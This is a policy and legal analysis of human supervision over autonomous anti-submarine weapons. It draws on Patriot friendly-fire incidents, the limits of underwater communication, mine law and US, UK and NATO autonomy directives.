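The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how supervision can fail in war. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries in automatic mode shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

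The first was a British Tornado. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot it down on 23 March. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that after the Tornado incident, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone readied them. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley, an army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and warned about its automatic mode in 1992.

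Radar interference then created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile but detected a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

The safeguard worked as designed, since the system could not fire until a person acted. But the officer either did not know or had forgotten that this action would order it to fire. The Hudson plan has a similar change of mode between search and attack. If a commander tells an armed UAV to close with a contact, the commander's understanding of whether that order permits it to drop a weapon must match the software's rules.

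Supervision was only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board (2005) also blamed the electronic system used to recognise friendly aircraft and the poor exchange of information between air defence units. It said the data were often too thin to establish exact causes, but it found that the army had trained operators to trust software suited to heavy missile attacks. The actual campaign involved nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. A submarine hunt usually allows more time than missile defence, but the enemy is similarly rare among a great deal of innocent traffic.

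The automation succeeded at its main task. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. But an approval rule can prevent mistakes by making a weapon nearly useless. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot. According to Hawley, this was often too slow for missile defence and effectively removed Patriot from combat.

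### What makes an approval meaningful

American policy had long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined it. In practice, officials would accept little more than "a warm body" at the console. An officer's approval of an attack on a submarine is meaningful only if the officer has time to think, information independent of the software's conclusion, suitable training and a real option to refuse.

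The time a commander has to decide depends on the submarine and the weapon. Suppose a small torpedo can find a submarine within one nautical mile of its aim point. If contact is lost, a torpedo aimed at the last known position must arrive within three minutes if the submarine is running at 20 knots, or within twelve minutes at five knots. Sensors that keep tracking the submarine give the commander longer, while communication delays leave less time. The software could also alert the commander when a contact first looks promising instead of waiting until a weapon is ready.

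The value of a second check depends on whether the person making it has independent information. Suppose an operator and a commander would each approve a quarter of false attack proposals, roughly the rate at which Smith and colleagues' participants accepted false cues. If their mistakes are independent, one false proposal in sixteen would get past both. If the commander sees only the operator's verdict and the classifier's score, they may make the same mistakes, and close to one in four could still get through. The commander should therefore also see the original sonar data, the times when the vehicles lost the contact and the positions of friendly submarines.

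Training has to include cases where the software is wrong. Hawley criticises the army for drilling Patriot crews in fixed procedures and for reducing their training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The army researchers who examined the shootdowns also recommended raising crews' expertise, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

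Skills also fade when people stop using them. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that navigators on the vessel *Korsvika* quickly lost skills to automation, and that practising by hand seemed to help. Sonar operators could likewise classify some contacts before seeing the software's answer. That would keep them in practice and show the navy how often they disagreed with the software.

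A commander's freedom to refuse an attack is hard to protect, because the commander may have to explain letting a submarine go but may never learn that a target they attacked was a whale. The vehicles should therefore keep tracking the contact after a refusal, so that the commander can ask for another look instead of choosing between firing and losing it.

A navy can test whether its commanders use this option by inserting attack proposals into exercises that the exercise staff know to be wrong. Approval records from patrols are not enough, because a commander who approves every proposal may have excellent software or may have stopped checking.

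## What happens when people and machines cannot communicate?

A commander can ask for another look at a contact only if the vehicle can receive the request and reply. Surface vessels and aircraft can usually do this within seconds, by radio or satellite. A submerged vehicle may need minutes to send a short report and may be unable to communicate for hours. A navy therefore has to decide in advance what an armed vehicle may do when it loses communication.

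### Links above the water

Radio between ships reaches little farther than the horizon. If a USV's antenna stands 5 metres above the sea and a frigate's stands 20, the two vessels lose contact at about 15 nautical miles. A UAV at 3,000 metres could relay messages to the same USV from nearly 130 nautical miles away. Beyond that, the USV depends on satellites.

Satellite links can carry raw sonar recordings, but one fault may cut off many vehicles at once. Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reports that a global failure of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 left two dozen US Navy USVs idle off California and stopped their test for almost an hour. In trials in April 2025, the network had trouble carrying data for several vehicles at once, though in its report the navy also blamed radios and network equipment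 from other suppliers.

Clark told Jeans that the benefits of such a widely available service outweigh the risk of an outage. That is a fair judgement for peacetime searches, where a submarine at 10 knots would move 10 nautical miles during an hour's outage. In a war, the opponent would try to cause the outage just as its submarines were passing.

### Links under water

Ordinary radio signals reach only a few centimetres into water, according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026), so submerged vehicles use acoustic modems, which turn data into sound. Long links have to use low frequencies, which carry less data, because water absorbs high frequencies more strongly.

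The table combines acoustic figures from *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) with optical ones from *A Survey of Rate-optimal Power Domain NOMA with Enabling Technologies* (2019).

| Link | Range | Data rate | Drawback in a submarine hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic modem, 1–10 kHz | Tens of kilometres, sometimes hundreds | Tens to hundreds of bits a second | Slow, and audible far away |
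| Acoustic modem, 10–100 kHz | A few kilometres | Thousands of bits a second | Needs a receiver nearby |
| Light | 50–100 metres | Up to about a billion bits a second | The vehicles almost have to meet |

These rates depend on the water. Echoes from the surface and the seabed arrive late and blur the signal, and the vehicles' movement shifts its frequency. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) adds that only a few research groups can gather good test data at sea, so a modem's advertised performance may not hold in a particular strait.

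Allied vehicles also need a common language. JANUS, which NATO adopted in 2017, was the first international standard for digital messages under water. It has a range of up to 10 kilometres at 11.5 kHz, and even its fastest standard band carries at most 125 bits a second. It lets modems from different manufacturers make contact and coordinate, but it does not define a full network with rules for relaying messages between vehicles. *Design and Performance Evaluation of SEANet, a Software-defined Networking Platform* (2024) notes that more and more commercial modems support it.

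### How long an order takes

Sound travels through seawater roughly 200,000 times slower than radio. A sound signal takes about 67 seconds to cover 100 kilometres, and a submarine at 20 knots moves nearly 700 metres in that time. At 100 bits a second, a 1,000-byte report takes 80 seconds to send, so the commander has the whole report about 147 seconds after the vehicle starts sending it.

If the commander replies at once with a 100-byte order, the exchange takes three minutes and 42 seconds. If the commander takes two minutes to decide, it takes nearly six minutes, and the submarine could travel 1.9 nautical miles in that time. The small torpedo in the earlier example has a search radius of one nautical mile, so it would probably miss if the vehicle aimed it at the reported position. A vehicle that still has contact can correct the aim by itself, but the commander's information about what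 else is nearby would still be out of date.

The low data rate also limits what the commander can check. Ten seconds of sound, at 4,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, is 640,000 bits. Sending it would take an hour and 47 minutes at 100 bits a second, or about a minute at 10,000. A ten-byte message takes less than a second at the lower rate, but has room only for a position, a label and a confidence score. With only that message, the commander would have to approve an attack based on the software's label and confidence score, without the independent evidence that makes a second check worthwhile.

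Adding vehicles makes the problem worse if they share a channel. Twenty vehicles taking turns at 100 bits a second would need about 27 minutes for each to send one 1,000-byte report.

Transmitting can also reveal the sender. A submarine's crew may hear an acoustic message without being able to decode it, and so learn that something is following them. Landreth and Pfau set this danger aside when they say that UUVs can communicate over longer distances.

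### Buoys, cables and surfacing

A gateway buoy, with an acoustic modem below the surface and a radio above, shortens the distance a message must travel underwater. If the buoy is five kilometres from the vehicle, sound reaches it in just over three seconds, and the link may carry thousands of bits a second. A single line across a strait 100 kilometres wide would need at least ten buoys. They would drift, and enemy patrols could find them. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* lists gateways that work reliably in realistic seas as an unsolved problem.

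Cables avoid both the delay and the noise. NATO has a test network of acoustic equipment on the seabed that engineers can control from shore by cable. Cables suit fixed arrays, but an opponent can cut them, and a vehicle that has to follow a submarine can't stay attached to the seabed.

A UUV can also surface to report by radio, but it may lose the submarine. If surfacing, sending and diving again take 20 minutes, a submarine at 10 knots moves 3.3 nautical miles in that time. A second vehicle could instead receive the recordings over a short-range optical link and carry them to the surface while the first kept tracking, but this would use two vehicles for one submarine.

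### Who can approve an attack?

Landreth and Pfau conclude that navies cannot control UUVs through a continuous link from anywhere in the world, as they do armed UAVs. Operators would direct a UUV while it was close to its parent submarine and receive only occasional updates when it was farther away.

A commander could authorise an attack before the vehicle goes silent, withhold permission until contact returns, or leave the decision to a crew close enough to communicate. Landreth and Pfau assume continuous human supervision of any UUV using a weapon, which in practice means a crew nearby. That crew would have the best information, but it might have to come within a few kilometres of the UUV, which would also bring it close to the submarine and the forces defending it. The Hudson Institute's plan uses uncrewed vehicles partly to keep people out of such waters.

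Arming only UAVs and USVs would avoid much of the difficulty, because they can keep a radio link while UUVs listen for submarines. But the Hudson plan also relies on armed UUVs at choke points, where surface vessels and aircraft would be most vulnerable to attack.

Some weapons outside anti-submarine warfare can already continue an attack without a communications link. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing contact. Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal. In both cases a person had chosen the target, and the attack followed soon afterwards. A UUV might wait for days, so the situation could change much more before it fired.

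### Rules for periods of silence

A commander can restrict an attack order to a certain area and period, and the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires such limits. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within them must break it off or ask an operator for input. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2023 version added the area limit.

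These limits protect ships outside the area, and friendly submarines if the navy keeps them out of it. They also let some enemy submarines escape. A submarine at 10 knots crosses an area 20 nautical miles wide in two hours. If the vehicle needs 90 minutes to detect and classify it, the vehicle has 30 minutes left to attack. A bigger area allows more time but contains more neutral ships.

A more cautious rule allows the vehicle to track while out of contact but not to attack. The Department of Defense adopted a version of this rule in a 2012 directive, which barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting targets that an operator had not already chosen when communications failed. The 2023 edition has no separate rule for lost communications, but it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

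Tracking without attacking protects neutral ships and whales from the software's mistakes, but it also means missing some chances to attack submarines. How many are missed depends on how long the vehicle can hold a contact. If it reports every six hours and a typical contact lasts two, only one contact in three will coincide with a report. The submarines in the other two cases will escape attack unless the vehicle breaks silence to request permission. Even a late report gives other searchers a place to start looking.

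Orders can also expire, either after a fixed time or when the vehicle loses its target. Just Security describes a case on land in which a commander approves an attack on a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks. At sea, a vehicle that loses a submarine and then finds one may have found a different boat. If each gap in tracking carries the same 5% risk of a mix-up as a handover in the earlier example, a commander who wanted to be at least 85% sure of the target would let the order expire at the fourth gap.

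A time limit on attacks protects against changes the vehicle cannot detect, such as a ceasefire. Suppose a UUV stays silent for 48 hours but may attack only during the first 12. If a submarine passes during those 48 hours, and is equally likely to do so at any time, there is a 75% chance that it will pass too late to be attacked. Extending the limit to 24 hours reduces that chance to 50%, but the UUV could then sink a submarine almost a day after the fighting had stopped.

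Very low frequency radio might help, because a large UUV near the surface could receive a short recall order through a trailing antenna, as crewed submarines do. The commander still wouldn't know whether the UUV had received the order.

Transferring control to a ship that still has a link, as in context-centric command, preserves human supervision and may lose fewer targets than an automatic ban on attack. But the new crew needs time to understand the contacts, and a submarine at 20 knots covers 3.3 nautical miles in ten minutes. Transferring control also does not help if no ship can communicate with the UUV.

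Vehicles can also use a shared plan to predict what the others are doing. If the plan sends one vehicle south at noon, its neighbour can search elsewhere without exchanging a message. This prevents duplicated searches and reduces the danger of firing at a friendly submarine. The Hudson Institute expects planning software to let forces keep using units that are cut off from senior commanders.

The longer the silence lasts, the less reliable the predictions become. Suppose the possible error in a friendly submarine's estimated position grew by half a nautical mile for every hour without contact. After 12 hours, the armed UUV would have to hold fire within six nautical miles of that position. If the submarine was expected at the centre of the 20-mile box, the UUV could not attack in 28% of the box. After 24 hours, it could not attack in about 95% of the box, and most enemy submarines passing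 through would escape.

The software's predictions should not include whether the commander would approve an attack. The software might guess correctly most of the time, but no person would have made the decision.

A navy could combine these rules by letting a UUV attack one submarine that a commander had already approved, inside a set area and for 12 hours, and only track any others. This would mean passing up some targets. The Department of Defense's directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the aims of the mission, so it does not expect a weapon to avoid all risk by never attacking.

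### If the control ship sinks

Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised this problem in November 2026, soon after Seahawk had sailed with an American carrier group. Smaller USVs had already stopped operating when the Starlink failure cut their communications. Vessels that stopped near a sunken warship would be easy targets for whatever had sunk it, though stopping may be the safest response in a test off California.

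The vehicles would need a list of ships and shore stations allowed to take over. They would also need a way to determine whether the control ship had sunk, lost its antenna or deliberately stopped transmitting. Two officers might give them conflicting orders if they switched to a new controller too quickly, and nobody would be in charge if they waited too long.

One solution is to make the controlling ship's authority over the vehicles expire unless the ship renews it, and to forbid anyone else from taking control until it expires. If authority lasted 30 minutes and the ship sank five minutes after renewing it, the vehicles would have no controller for 25 minutes. A submarine at 20 knots could travel more than eight nautical miles in that time. A shorter period would reduce the gap but require more transmissions, which an enemy could use to find the ship.

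A ship that takes over control of an uncrewed vessel also needs a trained crew. Personnel from USS Theodore Roosevelt operated Seahawk at the 2026 RIMPAC exercise, according to a Leidos release cited by The Straits Times. A detachment aboard a destroyer had done so in 2022. Crews from different ships can learn to run the vessel, but neither exercise shows that one ship can take over from another during a hunt.

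Uncrewed vehicles in a mixed group may also belong to different parts of the navy. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told DefenseScoop that USVs come under the surface force and UAVs under the aviation force. He wants a commander for all robotic systems but conceded that "we're not there yet". Such a commander could settle the order of succession in advance, though the navy would need a deputy elsewhere in case the commander's ship sank.

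The loss of a ship may also leave the vehicles without fuel. The Maritime Executive reports that the destroyer USS Chafee practised refuelling Seahawk at sea in September 2026. Caudle has stressed how difficult it is to use uncrewed systems across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. Sea Hunter's modelled endurance of 684 hours at 15 knots gives it a range of about 10,000 nautical miles, so it would need about half its fuel left to travel 5,000 nautical miles home.

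### Jamming, spoofing and capture

An opponent may cut off communication deliberately. The Hudson Institute describes Chinese and Russian concepts of war that combine physical and electronic attacks on an opponent's network with false information. Jamming drowns out a signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Jamming, spoofing and the capture of a vehicle each affect the rules for what a vehicle does when it loses contact differently.

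| Rule | Jamming | Spoofing | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and area limits | Blocks a recall but not an authorised attack | A false position may lead to an attack outside the area | May reveal where and when vehicles can attack |
| Tracking without attack | Prevents attacks while it lasts | A forged approval could release a weapon | May reveal that jamming prevents attacks |
| Expiry of orders | Blocks renewal, so authority lapses | An old order, recorded and sent again, may seem to renew it | May reveal how long a submarine should wait |
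| Transfer to another ship | May cause unnecessary transfers | An impostor could claim control | Stolen codes could help the impostor |
| Prediction of other units | Makes vehicles rely on older estimates | Feints can make the estimates wrong | May reveal the other vehicles' plans |

If vehicles hold fire whenever they lose contact, an opponent can protect a submarine by jamming them. Letting them attack whenever contact fails would remove that incentive, but then a broken antenna would also free them to fire. A commander can avoid both problems by approving in advance an attack on a particular submarine, within a set area and period, with the same limits whether or not the link works. Jamming then cannot change what the vehicle is allowed to do, though it can still block a recall. The jammer also has to transmit, which may help other forces find it.

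JANUS is an open standard, and anyone can build a modem that sends valid JANUS signals, so a navy cannot treat a correctly formatted message as proof of who sent it. Authentication codes make orders much harder to forge. A 16-byte code adds about 1.3 seconds to a message at 100 bits a second, an acceptable delay for an attack order. Each order would also need a serial number and an expiry time to prevent an enemy from recording it and sending it again later.

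Authentication does not protect a vehicle that has the wrong position. A UUV might surface, receive a false satellite fix and dive with that error. It could compare the fix with its own record of speed and heading, or with a chart of the seabed, and refuse to attack if they disagreed. That check would also stop it from attacking targets when the satellite fix was right but its own record had drifted.

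The capture of one vehicle is hardest to deal with when the others are silent. Each vehicle should have its own codes and erase them if someone opens it, so that one loss does not expose the whole group. If the erasure fails, the navy has to tell the other vehicles to ignore the captured one's codes, and a submerged UUV may not receive that warning until its next report. Codes that expire after 48 hours would limit the danger to two days, but a vehicle that stayed silent longer could no longer prove its identity or accept new orders.

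## Who may order an attack, and what do law and policy require?

A UUV that chose its own target after losing contact with its commander would have precedents. The Allies used homing torpedoes against U-boats from 1943, and in 1979 the US Navy introduced a mine that launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. No treaty forbids such weapons. American policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Some of the most specific legal limits come from rules on mines and neutral shipping that are much older than the software that controls UUVs.

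### Torpedoes and mines that choose a target

The Mark 24, the first American homing torpedo for use against submarines, steered towards propeller noise. An aircraft crew dropped it where a U-boat had just dived. It ran at about 12 knots and its battery lasted about ten minutes, so it could travel only about two nautical miles. The crew couldn't control what it hit, but they had just seen the U-boat and could usually see whether any ships were nearby.

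CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", lengthened the gap between the human decision and the attack from minutes to months. It was a Mark 46 lightweight torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. The capsule listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When a submarine came close enough, the capsule released the torpedo without human approval, and the torpedo found the target with its own sonar.

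CAPTOR was limited mostly by its location. It could attack only near its mooring, and the navy knew where that was. It could tell a submarine from a merchant ship but probably not a Soviet submarine from a British one, so commanders had to keep friendly submarines away from it.

The US Navy has been developing a successor called Hammerhead, which puts the newer Mark 54 torpedo in a similar capsule. The main change is how the mine reaches its position. The Hudson Institute wanted very large UUVs to carry Hammerheads to ports and straits, where a crewed minelayer would be in danger. Clark and Walton repeat the idea in the Hudson Institute's *Fighting into the Bastions* (2023), but write that the Mark 54 is unlikely to destroy a submarine because of its short range and small warhead. The short range matters less in a mine, because the submarine comes to it, but the warhead is just as small.

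Laying mines from a UUV also removes a human check. The captain of a crewed minelayer can see a fishing fleet over the chosen spot and call off the operation. A UUV with a navigation error of two nautical miles might, without anyone knowing, lay its mines in a lane the navy had promised to keep open.

### Is an armed UUV different in kind?

The table compares what people decide about each weapon. The times are rough.

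| Weapon | What a person decides | Time from decision to attack | Where it can attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | To fire at a contact | Minutes | Within the distance it can run |
| CAPTOR or Hammerhead | Where to lay the mine and when to arm it | Days to months | Near the mooring |
| Armed UUV that searches | The area, the period and the kind of target | Hours to weeks | Anywhere it can reach, unless its limits hold |

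A searching UUV's movement adds little to the danger it poses to neutral shipping when the ships are much faster than the UUV. If a UUV and a mine can each attack within one nautical mile, the UUV moves at 3 knots, and ships cross the area at 12 knots in all directions, the UUV meets less than 2% more ships than the mine does.

The more important difference is where those encounters happen. The mine can attack within about three square nautical miles of sea, while the UUV passes within reach of about 290 in 48 hours. A commander can check three square nautical miles for ferry routes and fishing grounds fairly easily, but checking 290 takes longer, and the results may be out of date within two days.

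Movement can also allow more checks before an attack. A mine has to fire or let the contact pass, while a UUV can follow it for an hour, listen from another angle and, if it has a communications link, request a decision from a commander. An armed UUV that stays in a small area and attacks only one kind of target is therefore not very different from CAPTOR. It becomes different when its software can choose a new place to search, because the person who sent it can no longer predict what it will encounter.

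### Following a submarine in peacetime

Any state may follow a foreign submarine on the high seas, as long as it takes care not to endanger other vessels. It may not stop or board the submarine, because warships there are immune from the jurisdiction of every state but their own.

The rules are stricter close to shore. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" in another state's territorial sea to travel on the surface and show their flag. Gathering intelligence there also forfeits the right of innocent passage. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts its navigation rules as customary law.

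An American UUV waiting underwater outside a foreign port in peacetime would have to stay at least 12 nautical miles from the coast. On a straight coast, a submarine leaving port could cross that limit anywhere along an arc about 38 nautical miles long. Covering the arc would take about seven sensors with a detection range of five kilometres, whereas one or two might cover the harbour entrance. Submarines may pass submerged through many international straits, but they have to keep moving. A UUV could go through such a strait but not lie in wait in a coastal state's territorial waters there.

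Following a submarine does not give anyone the right to attack it. In peacetime a government can order an attack only in self-defence, and the rules of engagement should state who decides whether the conditions for self-defence exist. A vehicle that trails submarines for years before a war should not be authorised to fire during that time, even if it carries a torpedo.

Mines are a partial exception to the separation between peace and war. The US Navy's legal handbook for commanders allows armed mines in international waters before a war only under strict conditions of self-defence. It restricts controlled mines less, because they cannot explode until someone sends an arming order. A navy could put Hammerhead mines in place during a crisis and arm them later. Clark and Walton describe mobile mines that would wait in designated areas "until commanded to activate". The order would still have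 to reach the mines under water, perhaps despite jamming.

### Attacking a submarine in wartime

Once a war has begun, an enemy warship is a lawful target anywhere outside neutral waters, and the attacker need not warn it first. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the ordinary law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Under that law, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

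Distinguishing military from civilian targets is simpler under water than on land in one respect, because nearly all large submarines are military. The attacker still has to establish that the contact is a submarine and that it belongs to the enemy. Merchant-ship tests suggest that classifiers make mistakes about whether a contact is a submarine. Establishing whose submarine it is can be harder, because a neutral state may lawfully send a submarine through a strait where two other states are at war, and that submarine may be of the same class as the enemy's.

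Whether a precaution is feasible depends on the circumstances. If a patrol aircraft overhead has a radio link to the weapon and the submarine is moving slowly, a commander would struggle to justify skipping a second look. If a UUV has to surface to contact its commander and would lose track of the submarine by doing so, the commander could argue that contact wasn't feasible. Some precautions need no communication. For example, navies can set anti-submarine torpedoes not to rise above a certain depth, which protects ships on the surface but lets a submarine at periscope depth escape.

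Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is still the main treaty on naval mines. It requires moored contact mines to become harmless if they break loose, and unmoored ones to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. States must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and announce danger zones as soon as military needs allow. The convention also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

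The treaty covers mines that explode on contact, so its wording does not cover CAPTOR. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that experts completed in 1994, applies similar rules to mines in general. The manual is not binding, but many navies consult it. Under its rules, a state must announce armed mines unless they can detonate only against military targets.

A navy could claim that exception for a mine that attacks only submarines, and would want to, because a secret mine is more useful. But if the mine's software sometimes mistakes a trawler for a submarine, the mine can attack a civilian vessel, and the navy should announce the mine. The false-alarm rate would then affect the navy's legal duty to announce the mine, as well as the number of torpedoes wasted.

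It is unclear how these rules apply to an armed UUV, which isn't moored and doesn't drift while its motor is running. But if its battery dies while it is carrying a live torpedo, it is about as dangerous as a loose mine, so a cautious navy would design it to disarm itself when power runs low or its authority expires.

States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review, before using any new weapon, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol, and although the United States has not, its Department of Defense carries out legal reviews as a matter of policy. For an armed UUV, reviewers would need to know how often its classifier fails in the waters where the navy means to use it, because tests off California would reveal little about how it performs in the Norwegian Sea in winter.

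### Is an uncrewed vessel a warship?

Under the usual legal definition, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, carries marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command and has a crew under military discipline. Lawyers disagree about whether the officer and crew must be aboard. If they must, no uncrewed vessel can be a warship. If they can work from another ship or from shore, Seahawk has a good claim to be a warship because a naval detachment controls it from a destroyer, but the claim is weaker for a UUV that nobody can contact for two days.

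Whether a UUV counts as a warship matters in wartime because states have long reserved the right to attack at sea to warships and military aircraft. The San Remo Manual and the Newport Manual, which the US Naval War College published in 2023, both address who may exercise that right. A UUV could be treated as a weapon of the ship that launched it, like a torpedo. That works well for a small vehicle launched from a submarine's torpedo tube, but is less convincing for an Orca that leaves a pier by itself and sails for a month. A contractor's vessel with civilian operators would not meet the definition of a warship, which is a strong reason to keep weapons off the vehicles in Atlantic Net.

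Whether another state may pick up the vehicle in peacetime depends on the same question. When the Chinese navy took an American glider in 2016, the Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel", while China said it had removed an unidentified device that might endanger shipping. Neither side gave up its position. A vehicle can have sovereign immunity as government property without being a warship, so the American claim did not settle whether the glider could lawfully attack.

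### American policy

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The department requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official who worked on the 2023 version wrote in War on the Rocks that the directive neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. A commander could therefore exercise judgment by choosing the area, period and target type in advance, if those limits suited the weapon and the place.

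Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. But the directive exempts some weapons from this review and does not cover others, and both gaps matter for submarine hunting.

The directive does not cover mines. A Hammerhead moored in a strait does not need senior approval under it, but a UUV searching the same strait with the same torpedo probably does. That gives officials a reason to call a slow armed UUV a mobile mine. The distinction made sense when mines stayed where the navy put them, but it makes less sense for the mobile mines Clark and Walton have in mind.

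Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from senior review if they defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attack, or if they defend uncrewed vessels. Software that lets a USV fire back at an attacking submarine could therefore avoid the review that an offensive version would need. In forward waters, defensive and offensive use may be hard to tell apart, because a USV that trails a submarine closely enough may provoke the attack it then answers. The exemption wouldn't cover a UUV that had lost contact, because nobody would be supervising it.

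Under the policy, how a weapon is used also matters. According to Just Security, the Pentagon fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could act autonomously, and only policy prevents the autonomous use. For such a weapon, a change in orders could remove human approval without changing the hardware.

Software updates also complicate weapon reviews. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. In the 2026 RIMPAC test, operators retrained a classifier in less than five minutes. Adding one new submarine sound may not count as a substantial change, but dozens of small updates could produce a classifier that behaves very differently from the approved one.

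The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. Suppose an unarmed USV labels a contact as an enemy submarine, and planning software assigns an armed UAV to attack it. The label may have been the most important decision, but the directive doesn't cover the vehicle that made it. CSIS wants to close this gap by classing software as a weapon if it can select and engage targets through the vehicles it directs. The software that runs the hunt in the Hudson Institute's plan would fall outside that definition as long as a commander had to order each attack, but would meet it if commanders could authorise attacks for a whole area in advance.

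These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and are controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Taken literally, that standard of control would be hard for a submerged UUV to meet.

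The deadline fell on 3 September. That week, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged the Pentagon to build human control into the new text. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 version was still the latest public one.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned the defence secretary in June about a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee had just voted to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, and notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The committee's draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an attack, and records of how the software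 chose its targets. The House version was looser, and passage was uncertain that summer.

Other documents point towards less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing current practice, so both statements may be accurate.

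Written policy also has limited force if programmes don't follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also guidelines, not part of the directive. Still, an armed UUV would need continuous monitoring more than most systems, because its operators would rarely see it work.

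### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The wording would allow a Type 93 to attack without a further order if the Royal Navy judged the limits adequate, although ministers haven't said they intend this.

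NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, but don't specify who must approve an attack. Allies also keep their own rules of engagement, so if a Norwegian frigate directed an armed British USV, the two governments would have to agree in advance whose permission the USV needed to fire.

Attempts to write international rules for lethal autonomous weapons have moved slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of such a weapon. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The treaty's rules on mines do not cover anti-ship mines at sea, so they have not replaced the Hague Convention.

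The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a vote.

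The agreement in Geneva created no new limit on submarine hunting. A binding text could still emerge by 2028, but it would need the consent of several of the states with the largest submarine fleets.

### Who should give the order?

Clark and Walton expect American commanders to want a person to check that an attack meets the rules of engagement before it begins. They therefore expect crewed submarines to remain central to offensive undersea warfare, because these can bring operators "close enough in time and space" to be accountable. Three years earlier, the Hudson Institute had suggested that commanders could manage some forward operations from American territory.

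The two views are compatible if which one applies depends on the vehicle's communications. An operator thousands of miles away can check a target for a UAV with a good satellite link, but a UUV under water needs someone nearby. Keeping someone nearby occupies attack submarines, which Clark and Walton want to free from hunting other submarines. They also recommend mines, which attack without a human checking the target. They appear to prefer human verification wherever the weapon allows it.

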